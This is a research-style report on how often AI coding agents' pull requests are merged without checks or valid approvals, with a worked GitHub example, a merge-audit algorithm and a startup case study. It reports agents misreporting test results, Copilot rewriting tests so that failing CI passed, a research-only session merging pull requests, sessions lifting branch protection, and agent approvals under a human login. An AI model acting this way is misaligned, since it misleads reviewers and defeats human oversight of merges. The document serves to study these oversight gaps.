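# Verification evidence in code changes written by AI agents: how often it is absent before merge, and how reviewers should read its absence

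## Pull requests, automatic checks and the kinds of evidence a change can carry

Verification evidence is anything a reviewer can inspect to help judge whether a code change works, such as the record of a test run, the tests themselves, a written test plan, or a command shown with its output. Reviewers have always seen changes with little such evidence, but the problem has grown with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a code repository (a project's files and their history), run commands and can propose changes on their own. Projects often accept these changes without a recorded test run, a usable test plan or a check that another person could repeat. Reviewers then have to interpret missing evidence, which is harder than interpreting a bad result.

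In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub, the largest host of code repositories. That was some 110 million pull requests, and the share was up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). Amplifying (2026), which runs a daily index of coding agents, found a visible agent mark on only 17.8% of 1,990 recent pull requests in data as of 1 December, but its sample covered only public repositories and an agent need not leave a mark. Projects merged 90% of the agent-started pull requests within two weeks in September, against about 86% of the others, according to a Japanese summary of GitHub's report, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

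### From a commit to a merge

In a hypothetical case, a user of a small open-source library complains that its date parser, the function that turns text such as "29 Feb 2028" into a date, rejects February 29. The complaint goes into the project's list of issues, and a maintainer assigns it to a coding agent.

The agent edits the parser and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of file changes with its own identifier. The commit goes on a branch, a separate line of commits, so the project's main branch doesn't change. The agent then pushes (uploads) the commit to GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the project. The fix changes 84 lines in one file. The agent ends the description with "all tests pass". It has added no test, and the pull request has no record of an automatic check.

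An agent-authored change is a pull request that a coding agent mainly wrote, whichever account opened it. The account may well be a developer's own, so its name doesn't reliably show who wrote the change.

GitHub's *Pull requests* lists the tabs a reviewer sees on a pull request. Conversation holds the description, comments and reviews, and Commits holds the history of the branch. Files changed shows the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new. Checks shows automated tests and builds, and Findings shows the results of automated code review, such as security alerts.

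Review often leads to more commits. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), the paper behind a public dataset of 932,791 agent-authored pull requests, describes a real example in which GitHub's Copilot agent wrote a patch for an issue and opened a pull request, a human reviewer commented, and the agent responded with another commit. Each new commit becomes the head revision, which is the last commit of the pull request and the exact version that a check or an approval should refer to. GitHub keeps a reference that always points to it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, if the two branches do not conflict, GitHub also keeps a simulated merge, which shows what the repository would look like if someone merged the pull request at that moment.

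Most projects of any size use continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds and tests each proposed change before the project accepts it. Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, reports that GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. These runs can include tests, security scans and checks that the new code fits with the rest of the project.

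When someone pushes a commit, GitHub by default creates a check suite, which is a container for results, and notifies the apps that have permission to write checks. Each app can then create check runs, as described in GitHub's *Using the REST API to interact with checks*. A check run records one CI job on one revision, with a start time, an end time and a conclusion such as success or failure. A push produces these results only if someone has set up a job to run in the repository. Otherwise, the check suite stays empty.

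Some outside services mark a commit with a commit status, an older and simpler record that lacks the detailed output of a check run. The Checks tab does not show commit statuses, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, so an automatic check may have reported back even if the tab is empty. The reviewer should also look at the merge box, where GitHub lists the statuses and who set them. In the date-parser case, both places are empty.

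People may then review the pull request, and anyone who can read the repository can do so. A reviewer can comment, request changes or approve. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines an approval as a signal that the changes are ready to merge. An approval records the reviewer's judgement, but it does not show whether the reviewer ran the code first.

The last step is the merge, which brings the commits into the target branch. A project can make that a protected branch, which has rules about who may change it and under what conditions. The rules can require a number of approvals, as well as required checks, which are check runs that the platform requires before it allows the merge. Projects have to turn these requirements on. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, collaborators can merge at any time if a project requires no checks, and even if it does require them, the rules don't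 apply to administrators by default. If the library with the date parser has no such rules, a maintainer can merge the 84 lines a minute after the agent proposes them.

### Kinds of verification evidence

The evidence that a change can carry varies a good deal in how much of it a reviewer can confirm. From least to most:

1. A bare statement that tests pass. The reviewer can confirm that someone wrote it and nothing else. "All tests pass" comes without a command, a revision or a number of tests.

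2. A test plan, the part of the description that sets out how someone tested the change or how someone should. For the date parser it might read: parse 29 February 2028 and expect a date, parse 29 February 2027 and expect an error. The reviewer can judge whether these steps would expose the bug. A plan is still no proof that anyone carried it out, and ticked boxes beside the steps add only another statement.

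3. A command with its output, such as the line that started the parser's tests, followed by a count of 41 passes. Here the reviewer can see which tests the author claims to have run and can notice if they are the wrong ones. But the output is pasted text. It may come from an earlier commit, and an agent may have trimmed it or made it up.

4. Tests included in the change. These sit in the diff, where the reviewer can read them and see whether they give the parser the date from the complaint. Reading a test does not reveal whether it passes, or whether anyone has ever run it.

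5. A recorded check run on the head revision. A server did the work, and the platform ties the result to one commit, often with a log to read. The reviewer no longer depends on the author's account. There is one soft spot: anyone with write permission can set the state of any status check in the repository, as GitHub acknowledges, so it is worth a glance at which app or person reported the result.

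6. A check that the reviewer repeats. This needs a re-runnable check, one whose author has described the command, the revision, the environment and the expected result fully enough for another person to do the same thing. The environment matters more than it may seem. Date code in particular can behave differently under another time zone or language setting.

Different kinds of evidence can be combined. A new leap-year test in the diff and a check run that executed it on the head revision are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because the reviewer can read what the test checks and see that the code passed it.

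The ranking covers only confirmation, not relevance. A recorded check run that examined only code formatting ranks high but has no bearing on leap years. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026), a study of verification evidence in agents' pull requests, argues that passing tests are only part of a reviewer's decision, because the evidence must also address the change's requirements and the logic it modifies. It also cautions that an older test file whose name matches the changed file may never run the lines that changed.

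### The four states of a check

For any check on the head revision, a reviewer may face one of four situations. GitHub defines nine possible conclusions for a completed check, which can be grouped roughly as follows.

| State | What the record shows | GitHub's usual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The check ran to completion on the revision and reported no problem | success |
| Failed | The check ran to completion on the revision and reported a problem | failure |
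| Inconclusive | The check started, or tried to, but its result gives no information about the code | timed_out, cancelled, stale, startup_failure, action_required, neutral |
| Absent | There is no record that the check ran on the revision | skipped, or no entry at all |

A check that is still queued or running has no state yet, and the reviewer can only wait for it.

GitHub designed the labels to manage merges, so they do not always match what happened to the code. A "skipped" job never ran, so for a reviewer it counts as absent evidence. Yet GitHub displays its status as "Success", and the job does not block a merge even when it is a required check. Skipping is also easy. On repositories that allow it, ending a commit message with the line "skip-checks: true" is enough, and in an agent-authored change the agent usually writes the commit message.

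A reviewer needs the log to interpret a "failure". If the job stopped because the server could not download a library, the tests never reached the parser and the result is actually inconclusive. A time-out, by contrast, can look inconclusive when the code is at fault, because a parser caught in an endless loop would produce the same label as a server problem. The summary of a check suite can also hide individual results, since the suite takes the conclusion with the highest priority among its check runs. In GitHub's example, a suite with one time-out, one success and one neutral result is marked as timed out, and the reviewer has to click through to see the success.

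How much each state should affect a reviewer's opinion of a change depends on how often sound and faulty changes end up in that state, which has to be measured.

### Absent evidence and absent verification

Evidence is absent when no record shows a check running on the revision in question. Reviewers can establish this from the pull request page, but they usually cannot establish that verification is absent, meaning that nobody checked the change at all, because, as Dautovi and Wu note, people may have recorded the verification somewhere else.

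Evidence missing from a pull request may exist elsewhere. Coding agents commonly run tests while they work, in a temporary environment on a company's servers or on a developer's laptop, and the output may stay in the session log. A contributor may have run the tests in a fork, a personal copy of the repository. A company may use an internal test system that does not report back to GitHub.

Records of checks also disappear, because GitHub archives them after 400 days and permanently deletes them ten days later. This hardly affects someone reviewing a new change, but it matters a great deal to anyone measuring how often evidence is missing across repositories. The pull requests in AIDev go up to 1 August 2025. On GitHub's schedule, the records of every check that ran by that date had been deleted by the middle of September 2026, so a researcher who queried GitHub for them today would find nothing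 and could easily assume that the checks never ran.

For the date parser change, the reviewer can read the 84 changed lines and compare the code with the complaint about leap years. The reviewer also knows that the agent claimed success, that the head revision has no check run or commit status, and that the diff contains no test.

The reviewer cannot tell from the page which tests the agent ran, if any, or what "all" refers to. The agent may have run the library's whole test suite on the final version and seen every test pass. It may have run one test file, then made a last edit without running it again. Or it may have run nothing and written the sentence because pull request descriptions often contain one like it. If tests did run, the page doesn't show which time zone and language settings they used. It also doesn't show why there is no check run. The project may have no CI, or its CI may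 not have started for this change. The reviewer could probably find out which by looking at a few neighbouring pull requests.

Even the most favourable of these histories would not show that the bug is fixed. The agent added no test, so only the existing tests passed. If they also passed before the change, while the parser was still rejecting 29 February, then they do not cover the bug, and a second pass is no evidence that the agent has fixed it.

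## Checking whether the merged revision was tested and approved

The date-parser change had no check run. A page that shows a passing check and an approval needs more careful reading, because either may belong to a revision that the project did not merge. For example, an agent can push a new commit a minute after a person approves the old one. A test can also finish after the merge. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how to find such cases in GitHub's records. Under its method, a merge passes if, beforehand, someone other than the author approved the head revision and the required check succeeded on that same revision.

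### The algorithm, line by line

In plain words, the procedure for one merged pull request is:

```
Given: the author, the merge time T and the head revision h
1  A = approvals by other accounts, submitted before T
2  approved = at least one approval in A is for h
3  R = runs of the required check on h that started before T
4  if R is empty:
5      checked = false
6  otherwise:
7      r = the run in R that started last
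8      checked = r succeeded and finished before T
9  return approved and checked
```

The head revision h is often not the commit that ends up on the main branch, because many projects squash a pull request's commits into a single new one when they merge it. The approvals and earlier check runs stay with h, so a reader won't find them by looking up the squashed commit.

Line 1 collects the approvals. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* describes each review as having an account, a state, a submission time and the identifier of a commit. When GitHub dismisses an approval, its state changes to "dismissed", so line 1 does not collect it. Manji's written definition also requires the approval to be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, so a later request for changes cancels it. The published pseudocode lacks this step, so implementations should add it.

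Line 2 compares commits, so an approval of an earlier revision fails the check, however small the later edit. Even a match needs some caution. If a program submits an approval without a commit identifier, the approval applies to the newest commit by default, so an agent could read one revision and approve another that someone pushed in the meantime.

Line 3 looks for runs of the required check by its exact name. A passing formatting job does not count, and neither does a test run that started after the merge, even if it passed.

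When evidence is absent, lines 4 and 5 give the result "false". A failed check gives the same result, so it helps to record the reason each time. Manji distinguishes a missing approval, an approval of an earlier revision, a failed check, a check that was still running, and a check that had not started before the merge.

If the check ran more than once, lines 6 to 8 use the last run that started before the merge. That run must have finished before the merge with the conclusion "success". Line 9 requires both the approval and the check.

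If the maintainer merges the date-parser fix as it stands, A and R are both empty and the merge fails on both counts. A fuller record can be more misleading. Suppose that the library has set up a required check called `test` and that a second maintainer reviews the fix:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent pushes the 84-line fix |
| 10:04 | `test` succeeds on this commit |
| 10:10 | The second maintainer approves |
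| 10:12 | The agent pushes another commit, which adds a test for 29 February |
| 10:13 | `test` starts on the new commit |
| 10:15 | The first maintainer, an administrator whom the rules exempt by default, merges |
| 10:17 | `test` succeeds on the new commit |

Both `approved` and `checked` are false for h, the commit from 10:12, even though the page shows an approval and a passing check an hour later. The only approval is for the commit from 10:00, and the run on h started before the merge but finished two minutes after it. The code may well be correct, but the maintainer didn't know that when merging it.

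Even when `checked` is true, the merged code may differ from what the server tested. According to GitHub, a workflow (an automated set of jobs) that GitHub Actions starts for a pull request tests a simulated merge of the branch into its target by default. If other people's changes reach the target branch after that test, nobody has tested the final combination. A project can require the branch to be up to date before a merge, but Manji's procedure does not include that rule.

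R can also be empty for innocent reasons. These workflows do not run while the pull request conflicts with its target branch. If the date-parser agent was GitHub's Copilot, they may also have been waiting for a person to start them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that by default they do not run until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows".

### Twelve weeks at one company

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, and applied the procedure to its product repository. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a firm protects its clients' data, and wanted to show who had approved each change. Manji ran many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly through a personal GitHub account. Two engineers reviewed pull requests and also used agents to write code.

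The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Only 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line in a commit that lists the agent as co-author. The other 428 came from Manji's account without a marker, and Manji infers agent involvement because agent sessions opened nearly everything from that account. Session transcripts, which survive from 14 September onward, strongly support this inference. They contain the opening command for 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests they could cover. In this repository, counting only visible markers would have found about a third of the changes linked to agents.

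Of the remaining pull requests, 66 came from the engineers' accounts and had no marker, though an agent may still have written some of them. Another 63 came from a bot that updates third-party libraries, which Manji leaves out of the main results.

The rule required one approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a check named `test`. In the setup period, administrators could merge without the approval. In the transition period, the team suspended the rule for some merges. From 3 October, the rule stayed in force.

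| Period in 2026 | Merges | Approval on head revision | Passing check on head revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |

In the setup period only 26% of merges passed, usually because they lacked a valid approval. The check had succeeded in time on 379 of the 391 merges. In 264 cases nobody other than the author had approved before the merge, and in 22 more the approval was for an earlier revision. These counts imply that 276 of the 288 failed merges had a passing check and lacked only a valid approval.

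All 18 pull requests that failed in the transition period lacked approval before the merge. Fourteen got it afterward and four never did. Four of the 18 also lacked a passing check. In the enforced period, all 263 merges into the main branch passed, and the six failures were merges into other branches.

The main branch should have a perfect score while the rule is on, since GitHub blocks merges that break it. The calculation is useful for finding merges that the rule did not cover. It takes only roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for all 786 pull requests.

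The rates describe one repository and a team of three, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The repository and transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the counts. Public repositories need their own counts. The ways evidence went missing are more general, because they depend largely on how GitHub works.

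### How evidence went missing or misled

Seventeen of the 18 failures in the transition period happened because the team had briefly suspended the rule to merge into the main or production branch. During a security clean-up that the team had logged as an emergency, agent sessions using Manji's account lifted the protection for a single merge and restored it straight afterwards, in one case after ten seconds.

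GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so anyone who looked later would have found a fully protected branch. Manji had to reconstruct the history from the team's change log and the session transcripts, because the company's GitHub plan did not give programs access to the audit log. Current settings are therefore weak evidence about a past merge, and a reviewer can learn more by examining the merge itself.

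On 1 October, the team's merge script wrongly logged four merges as green, meaning that CI had passed. After a failed job was rerun, the script checked only the "combined status" of the whole pull request, not the result of `test` itself. Three of the pull requests had a completed, failed run of `test`, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The rule was off at the time, so the script was the only safeguard. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may have been sound.

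GitHub offers a summary called the combined status, which *REST API endpoints for commit statuses* defines as "success" if the latest commit status from every service is a success. But GitHub notes that GitHub Actions produces check runs, not commit statuses. In a project that runs its tests on GitHub Actions and gets a commit status only from a separate security scanner, the combined status could therefore be "success" while the tests fail. Bashi AI's script now looks up the required check on the head revision.

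Approvals also went out of date. In the transition and enforced periods, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests, or 25%, because the head revision changed after the review. The reasons were mostly mundane:

- 29 approvals lapsed when someone, or an agent, merged the main branch into the pull request's branch to bring it up to date.
- 51 lapsed after a rewrite of the branch's history, which left the approved commit out of it.
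- 26 lapsed because of new commits on top of the approved one.

A reviewer approved the new head revision before the merge in 83 of the 84 pull requests. One engineer described approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged as "close to zero effort", so a renewed approval does not always mean that the reviewer read the changes again.

This protection is off unless a project turns it on for a branch or pattern of branches. Dismissed approvals remain visible in a pull request's history, so a researcher who counts every approval in an export will count too many.

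The six failures in the enforced period came from a single episode on 14 October. Agent sessions had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one targeted the main branch, and each of the others targeted the branch of the one below it. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a written review. About a minute later, an agent session merged the upper seven from the top down, each into the branch below it, in 58 seconds.

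Each of these merges added a commit to the pull request below, so that pull request had a new head revision just before it was merged. Only the top one still had a valid approval and a passing check. For the other six, the approval was for an older revision and `test` had not started on the new one. The checks began about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all six passed.

The merges broke no company rule, and nothing blocked them because the company protected only its main and production branches. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, reached the main branch about 50 minutes later with a fresh approval and a passing check, so the episode did not put untested code into the product. However, the approvals and checks on six merges cannot justify them. The final approval covered the whole redesign at once, and it is unclear from the record whether the engineer read the combined change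 as closely as the eight parts.

A reviewer should therefore check which branch a pull request targets before relying on the project's rules. GitHub warns that when a team builds a stack of pull requests by hand, protection rules and CI often apply only to the bottom one. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, its own stacking feature, still in public preview, applies the rules of the branch at the base of the stack to every pull request in it.

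### Approvals that an agent submitted

All 263 merges into the main branch in the enforced period had an approval that formally met the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent marker. An agent had helped write the code and an agent had submitted the approval, but on GitHub it looked as if one person had checked another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production.

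Manji had intended the process to work this way. A session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that CI had passed on the current revision, and submitted the approval with Manji's login. In the transition and enforced periods, the account approved 86 pull requests, not counting the bot's, and Manji traced each approval to a session. A hand check of 15 of these matches found no errors. Of the 88 approval commands, 57 ran a script that approved only if every check on the head revision had passed, so those approvals partly repeat what the check run had already established.

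GitHub's review record identifies the account that submitted an approval, but not the person or program that made the decision. Manji and the sessions used the same login, so their approvals look identical. The transcripts show which session sent the command, but not whether Manji had read the change, accepted the agent's recommendation or left the decision to the agent. Manji reports deciding personally in some cases and delegating in others, but kept no record of which. Because nobody can now establish who decided, the 71 should not be counted as merges that no person had considered.

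The other 192 merges relied on an engineer's approval, and 185 of those were pull requests that Manji's account had opened. They are not a purely human comparison group either. One of the two engineers told Manji that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks the findings and decides whether to post it. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

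The text of an approval can also matter. The same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. The algorithm would not detect this because it does not read the review text.

Similarly, the merge record shows which account merged a change, but not whether a person or an agent did it. Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges in the transition and enforced periods. For 262 of those 317, an agent session had issued the merge command or run a merge script, and for 24 more, a session had told GitHub to merge automatically once the conditions were met. An agent's written instructions aren't reliable evidence of what it did, either. In August, a session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests,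 and the team found out only through a routine query.

An agent's approval is easier to recognise when the agent has its own account. Since September 2026, administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval just as it cancels a person's.

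Line 1 of the algorithm would accept such an approval, since Copilot is not the author. A reader who wants to know whether a person approved has to filter out agents' accounts. For Copilot's own pull requests, the reader also has to exclude approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change. GitHub does not count that approval, but a simple comparison of account names would accept it. If the agent in the date-parser case was Copilot, approval from the maintainer who assigned the issue would not count.

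### Mistakes in reading the record

A common mistake is to look only at the latest attempt. According to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*, people with write permission can repeat a run on the same commit up to 50 times within 30 days of the first. The page then displays the newest attempt and keeps the others in a menu labelled "Latest". GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check runs* also lists "latest" as the default filter, so a researcher has to request "all". The API returns 30 results per page unless the request specifies more, so a commit with many jobs needs several requests.

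Suppose `test` fails on the date-parser fix, the maintainer merges anyway, and someone reruns it successfully an hour later. The default list would contain only the successful rerun. A casual reader would conclude that the tests had passed. The algorithm, given the same list, would find no run that started before the merge and report the evidence as absent. Both would be wrong, because the check had failed before the merge.

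The full list of runs is useful even when the last run before the merge succeeded. Manji's procedure treats a success after nine failures the same as a first-attempt success, but nine failures on unchanged code suggest that the test is unreliable. An engineer at Bashi AI found that a test in an agent-built pull request failed in three of five local runs while CI passed, which the engineer called "green by luck".

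Readers can also go wrong by adopting GitHub's definition of a pass, which allows a merge if a required check's conclusion is success, skipped or neutral. Line 8 accepts only "success". According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, if a filter or a commit message skips a whole workflow, its required checks stay pending and block the merge, but a single job skipped by a condition counts as a success.

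The most awkward case is a required job that waits for other jobs. If one of those fails, GitHub skips the waiting job by default, and the skip may not block the merge. Projects that split their tests into parallel jobs often require only a final job that collects the results, so a failed test may not block the merge unless that final job is set to run even when other jobs fail. Bashi AI adopted a final job of this kind on 7 October. Manji found no skipped or neutral required checks in the study, so this problem does not affect the counts.

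The same change shows why a check's name is not enough to tell a reader what was tested. Before 7 October, `test` was one job that ran the tests, and afterwards it collected results from other jobs. A security test the team added on 8 October ran only after merges and was never part of `test`. A reader comparing merges from different weeks needs to know what the check included when each merge happened.

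Finally, a record may be missing because GitHub deleted it. In addition to applying the 410-day limit to all check data, GitHub starts to delete older runs once a check suite holds more than 1,000 with the same name. For an old merge, line 5 should therefore return "unknown" instead of "false". Manji's merges were recent enough to avoid the time limit. None of the 24 failures in the transition and enforced periods depends on missing check data alone, because four of the pull requests were never approved and each of the others had a late approval, a completed failed run or a run that started after the merge.

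Approvals last longer than check runs because GitHub does not let anyone delete a submitted review, although a later dismissal overwrites its state. If the library merges the date-parser fix in December 2026 with a proper approval and a passing check, a researcher who looks it up in the spring of 2028 will still find the approval, but the check run will be gone.

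## How often agent changes are merged without a CI run

At the company Manji studied, nearly every merge had a passing check even before the team enforced its merge rule. Passing checks were much less common in the main public count. Of 6,337 agent-authored changes that developers merged up to August 2025, about 18% had no check run and about 19% had a failing result. These figures are harder to interpret than they look, partly because researchers must first identify which changes came from an agent.

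### Finding agent-authored changes

GitHub does not reliably record whether an agent wrote a pull request, so researchers look for traces that agents leave, such as an account, a branch name or a line in a commit message.

Bot accounts are the most reliable trace of an agent's work. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, opens pull requests from an account called "devin-ai-integration", so a search for that author finds them. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for agents and checked samples of the matches by hand. Every bot-account match in their samples was genuine. But many agents work through a developer's own account. In data up to late 2025, bot accounts identified 28,154 commits by Claude Code, which is 3.3% of the 850,157 found by also searching commit messages for signatures.

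Branch names work well for identifying changes by agents that follow a fixed naming pattern. Copilot, Codex and Cursor usually put their work on branches that begin with "copilot/", "codex/" or "cursor/", and GitHub's search can filter by these prefixes. The search misses a change if a developer moves the agent's commits to another branch, and it wrongly includes changes by people who happen to pick such a name. It also finds little of Claude Code's work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists about 20,700 matches for "claude/" branches on 20 October 2025, compared with 2.7 million commits that carry Claude's e-mail address.

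Claude Code often adds the co-author line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to its work, and researchers can look for it in the commits or in the pull request's description. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) looked in the description, so a change with the line only in its commits could have ended up in its human group. Searching the main branch's history can also miss agent changes, because a squash merge can drop the line. Developers can also switch off all these traces in the agent's settings, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026). Message searches also return false matches. In Khosravani and Mockus's samples, 75% of the matches were genuine in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data.

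Some researchers look for configuration files such as CLAUDE.md, which hold instructions for an agent. These files show that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not which changes the agent wrote.

Which agents appear in a dataset depends largely on the search method. AIDev, which finds agents through pull requests, misses 79% of the repositories where Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits in the same months. Their commit search found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories.

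The changes that a search misses may also be merged at a different rate from those it finds. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that define a project's servers, networks and access rights. They checked every commit for traces of agents. Changes with traces only in their commits outnumbered those openly labelled as agent work by 2.6 to 1. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's work when a developer had pushed it, but 70.3% when Copilot had opened the pull request itself.

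### What AIDev contains

Most studies of CI results for agent changes use the AIDev dataset or copy its search method. Li and colleagues collected its pull requests from 116,211 repositories, and the pull requests date from December 2024 to 1 August 2025. They also curated a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues calculated how many of these 33,596 pull requests the projects merged.

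| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | In the curated subset | Share of the subset merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Devin | 29,744 | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 459 | 59.0% |
| All five | 932,791 | 33,596 | 71.5% |

Codex accounts for 87% of the full dataset and 65% of the subset, so any average over AIDev mostly describes Codex in the summer of 2025.

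The subset includes comments, reviews, commits, changed files and a timeline of events for each pull request, but no check runs, so each research team had to fetch the CI results from GitHub. GitHub no longer has those results, so anyone rechecking the figures depends on the files the teams saved.

A later release of the dataset covers January 2025 to March 2026 and adds Google's agent Jules. Its subset of repositories with more than 100 stars has 361,296 pull requests. But *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that the share without usable data on which files had changed rose from zero in January 2025 to over 30% by October and 66% in March 2026. Without that data, a researcher can't tell code changes from documentation changes.

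### The main count

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) used a search adapted from AIDev's to find pull requests by Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Codex up to 1 August 2025. It found 28,769 in repositories with at least 100 stars. The study kept only those from developers who had opened pull requests before 2025 and had used agents in just one of the repositories, and it dropped pull requests that were still open. This left 9,427, of which 6,819 were merged.

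The study measured the share of a project's closed pull requests that each developer had written or reviewed. It classed roughly the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral. Peripheral developers aren't necessarily newcomers or outsiders, and those in the CI count had permission to merge.

The CI count includes only changes where the same developer gave the agent the task and merged the result. There were 5,319 such changes from peripheral developers and 1,018 from core developers, together 93% of all the merged changes. The check-run data came from GitHub. The last row and last column below are calculated from the paper's percentages, assuming these are shares of pull requests.

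| Result | Peripheral developers | Core developers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 43.1% | 51.2% | 44.4% |
| Failure | 20.0% | 16.5% | 19.4% |
| No check | 19.1% | 11.2% | 17.8% |
| Remainder | 17.8% | 21.1% | 18.3% |

About 1,130 of the 6,337 merged changes were merged without a CI run, including about 1,016 by peripheral developers and 114 by core developers. The pooled rate is close to the rate for peripheral developers because they merged five times as many changes as core developers did.

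Cynthia and colleagues conclude that core developers insist more consistently on passing checks. That may be true, but core and peripheral developers often worked in different repositories, so differences in project setup could produce the same gap. A few heavy users could also skew the comparison. Peripheral developers had a median of 2 agent changes each but a mean of 6.1, so someone who merged hundreds of changes in a project without CI would raise the whole group's rate.

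One of their examples shows how a change can end up in the failure row. A peripheral developer asked Copilot to migrate a set of tests in Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components. Copilot's first commit failed the CI run, and the developer pointed this out. Copilot pushed another commit and reported that "all tests are now passing", but the CI run failed again. After two more attempts, the developer said again that the tests were failing. Copilot then changed the tests to match how the component actually behaved, and the main CI run passed. Two integration checks, which test how parts of the software work together, were still failing when the developer merged the change.

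A reviewer could compare Copilot's claim with the check run and see that it was wrong, which is impossible in the date-parser case.

### The missing fifth

The published categories add up to only 82.2% for peripheral developers and 78.9% for core developers. They should add up to 100%, because under the paper's rule a change counted as a success if every check run on it ended in "success", and as a failure otherwise.

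Perhaps the remainder consists of changes with skipped, neutral or cancelled runs, which Cynthia and colleagues may have counted separately from failures. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) excluded 9,404 of 71,241 agent-triggered runs, or 13%, because they had neither succeeded nor failed. If this explanation is right, some changes in the remainder may have passed nine tests while an irrelevant job was skipped, while others may have had every job skipped, leaving them with no more evidence than a change without any check run. The share of merges without usable evidence would then be between 18% and 36%.

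Alternatively, the success and failure figures may not be shares of pull requests. The paper refers to success outcomes "in all the check_suites", and one pull request can have several suites. In that case the columns should not add up to 100%, and the 20.0% would not mean that developers merged one change in five with a failing check. The no-check figures would be safer to read as shares of pull requests, since the paper describes them as the rate of merging without any checks.

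If the team did apply the strict rule, the failure row includes otherwise successful changes in which even one job was skipped. The paper also doesn't specify which commit of each pull request the team looked up, so some results may belong to earlier revisions.

The 17.8% is therefore usable as a rough estimate for the sample, while the failure rate is less certain.

### What the rate leaves open

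A project without CI can't produce a check run, however careful its developers are. Shah and colleagues found GitHub Actions workflow files in 2,355 of AIDev's 2,807 curated repositories; the other 16% had none. Those repositories could account for most of the no-check rate or very little of it, depending on how many agent changes they merged.

The count would have missed CI in some projects, because Cynthia and colleagues requested check runs but not commit statuses. A project that used only commit statuses would appear never to have run CI. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) found 200 such projects among 912 with automatic checks (22%), though its sample was limited to Java projects from before coding agents became common.

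Some changes merged without a check may not have needed tests. About a fifth of the merged agent changes in each group were documentation, and many projects don't run their tests for those. The paper does not report how often each type of change was merged without a check, so it is unclear how much of the 17.8% involved code.

Projects often run CI only for pull requests that target the main branch. Of the merged changes, 77.8% of peripheral developers' and 85.8% of core developers' went into that branch. A change merged into another branch may have had its first check later, when someone merged that branch in turn.

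The count also misses any tests that the agent ran in its own temporary environment.

Finally, human changes may lack checks just as often. No one seems to have published a count of human merges without a check run in the same repositories and months as the agent merges. Dautovi and Wu retrieved CI results for 1,454 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests, but they mainly measured whether the evidence fitted the change. They also found no suitable human counterpart in the same repository for 2,194 of the 3,760 agent changes they sampled.

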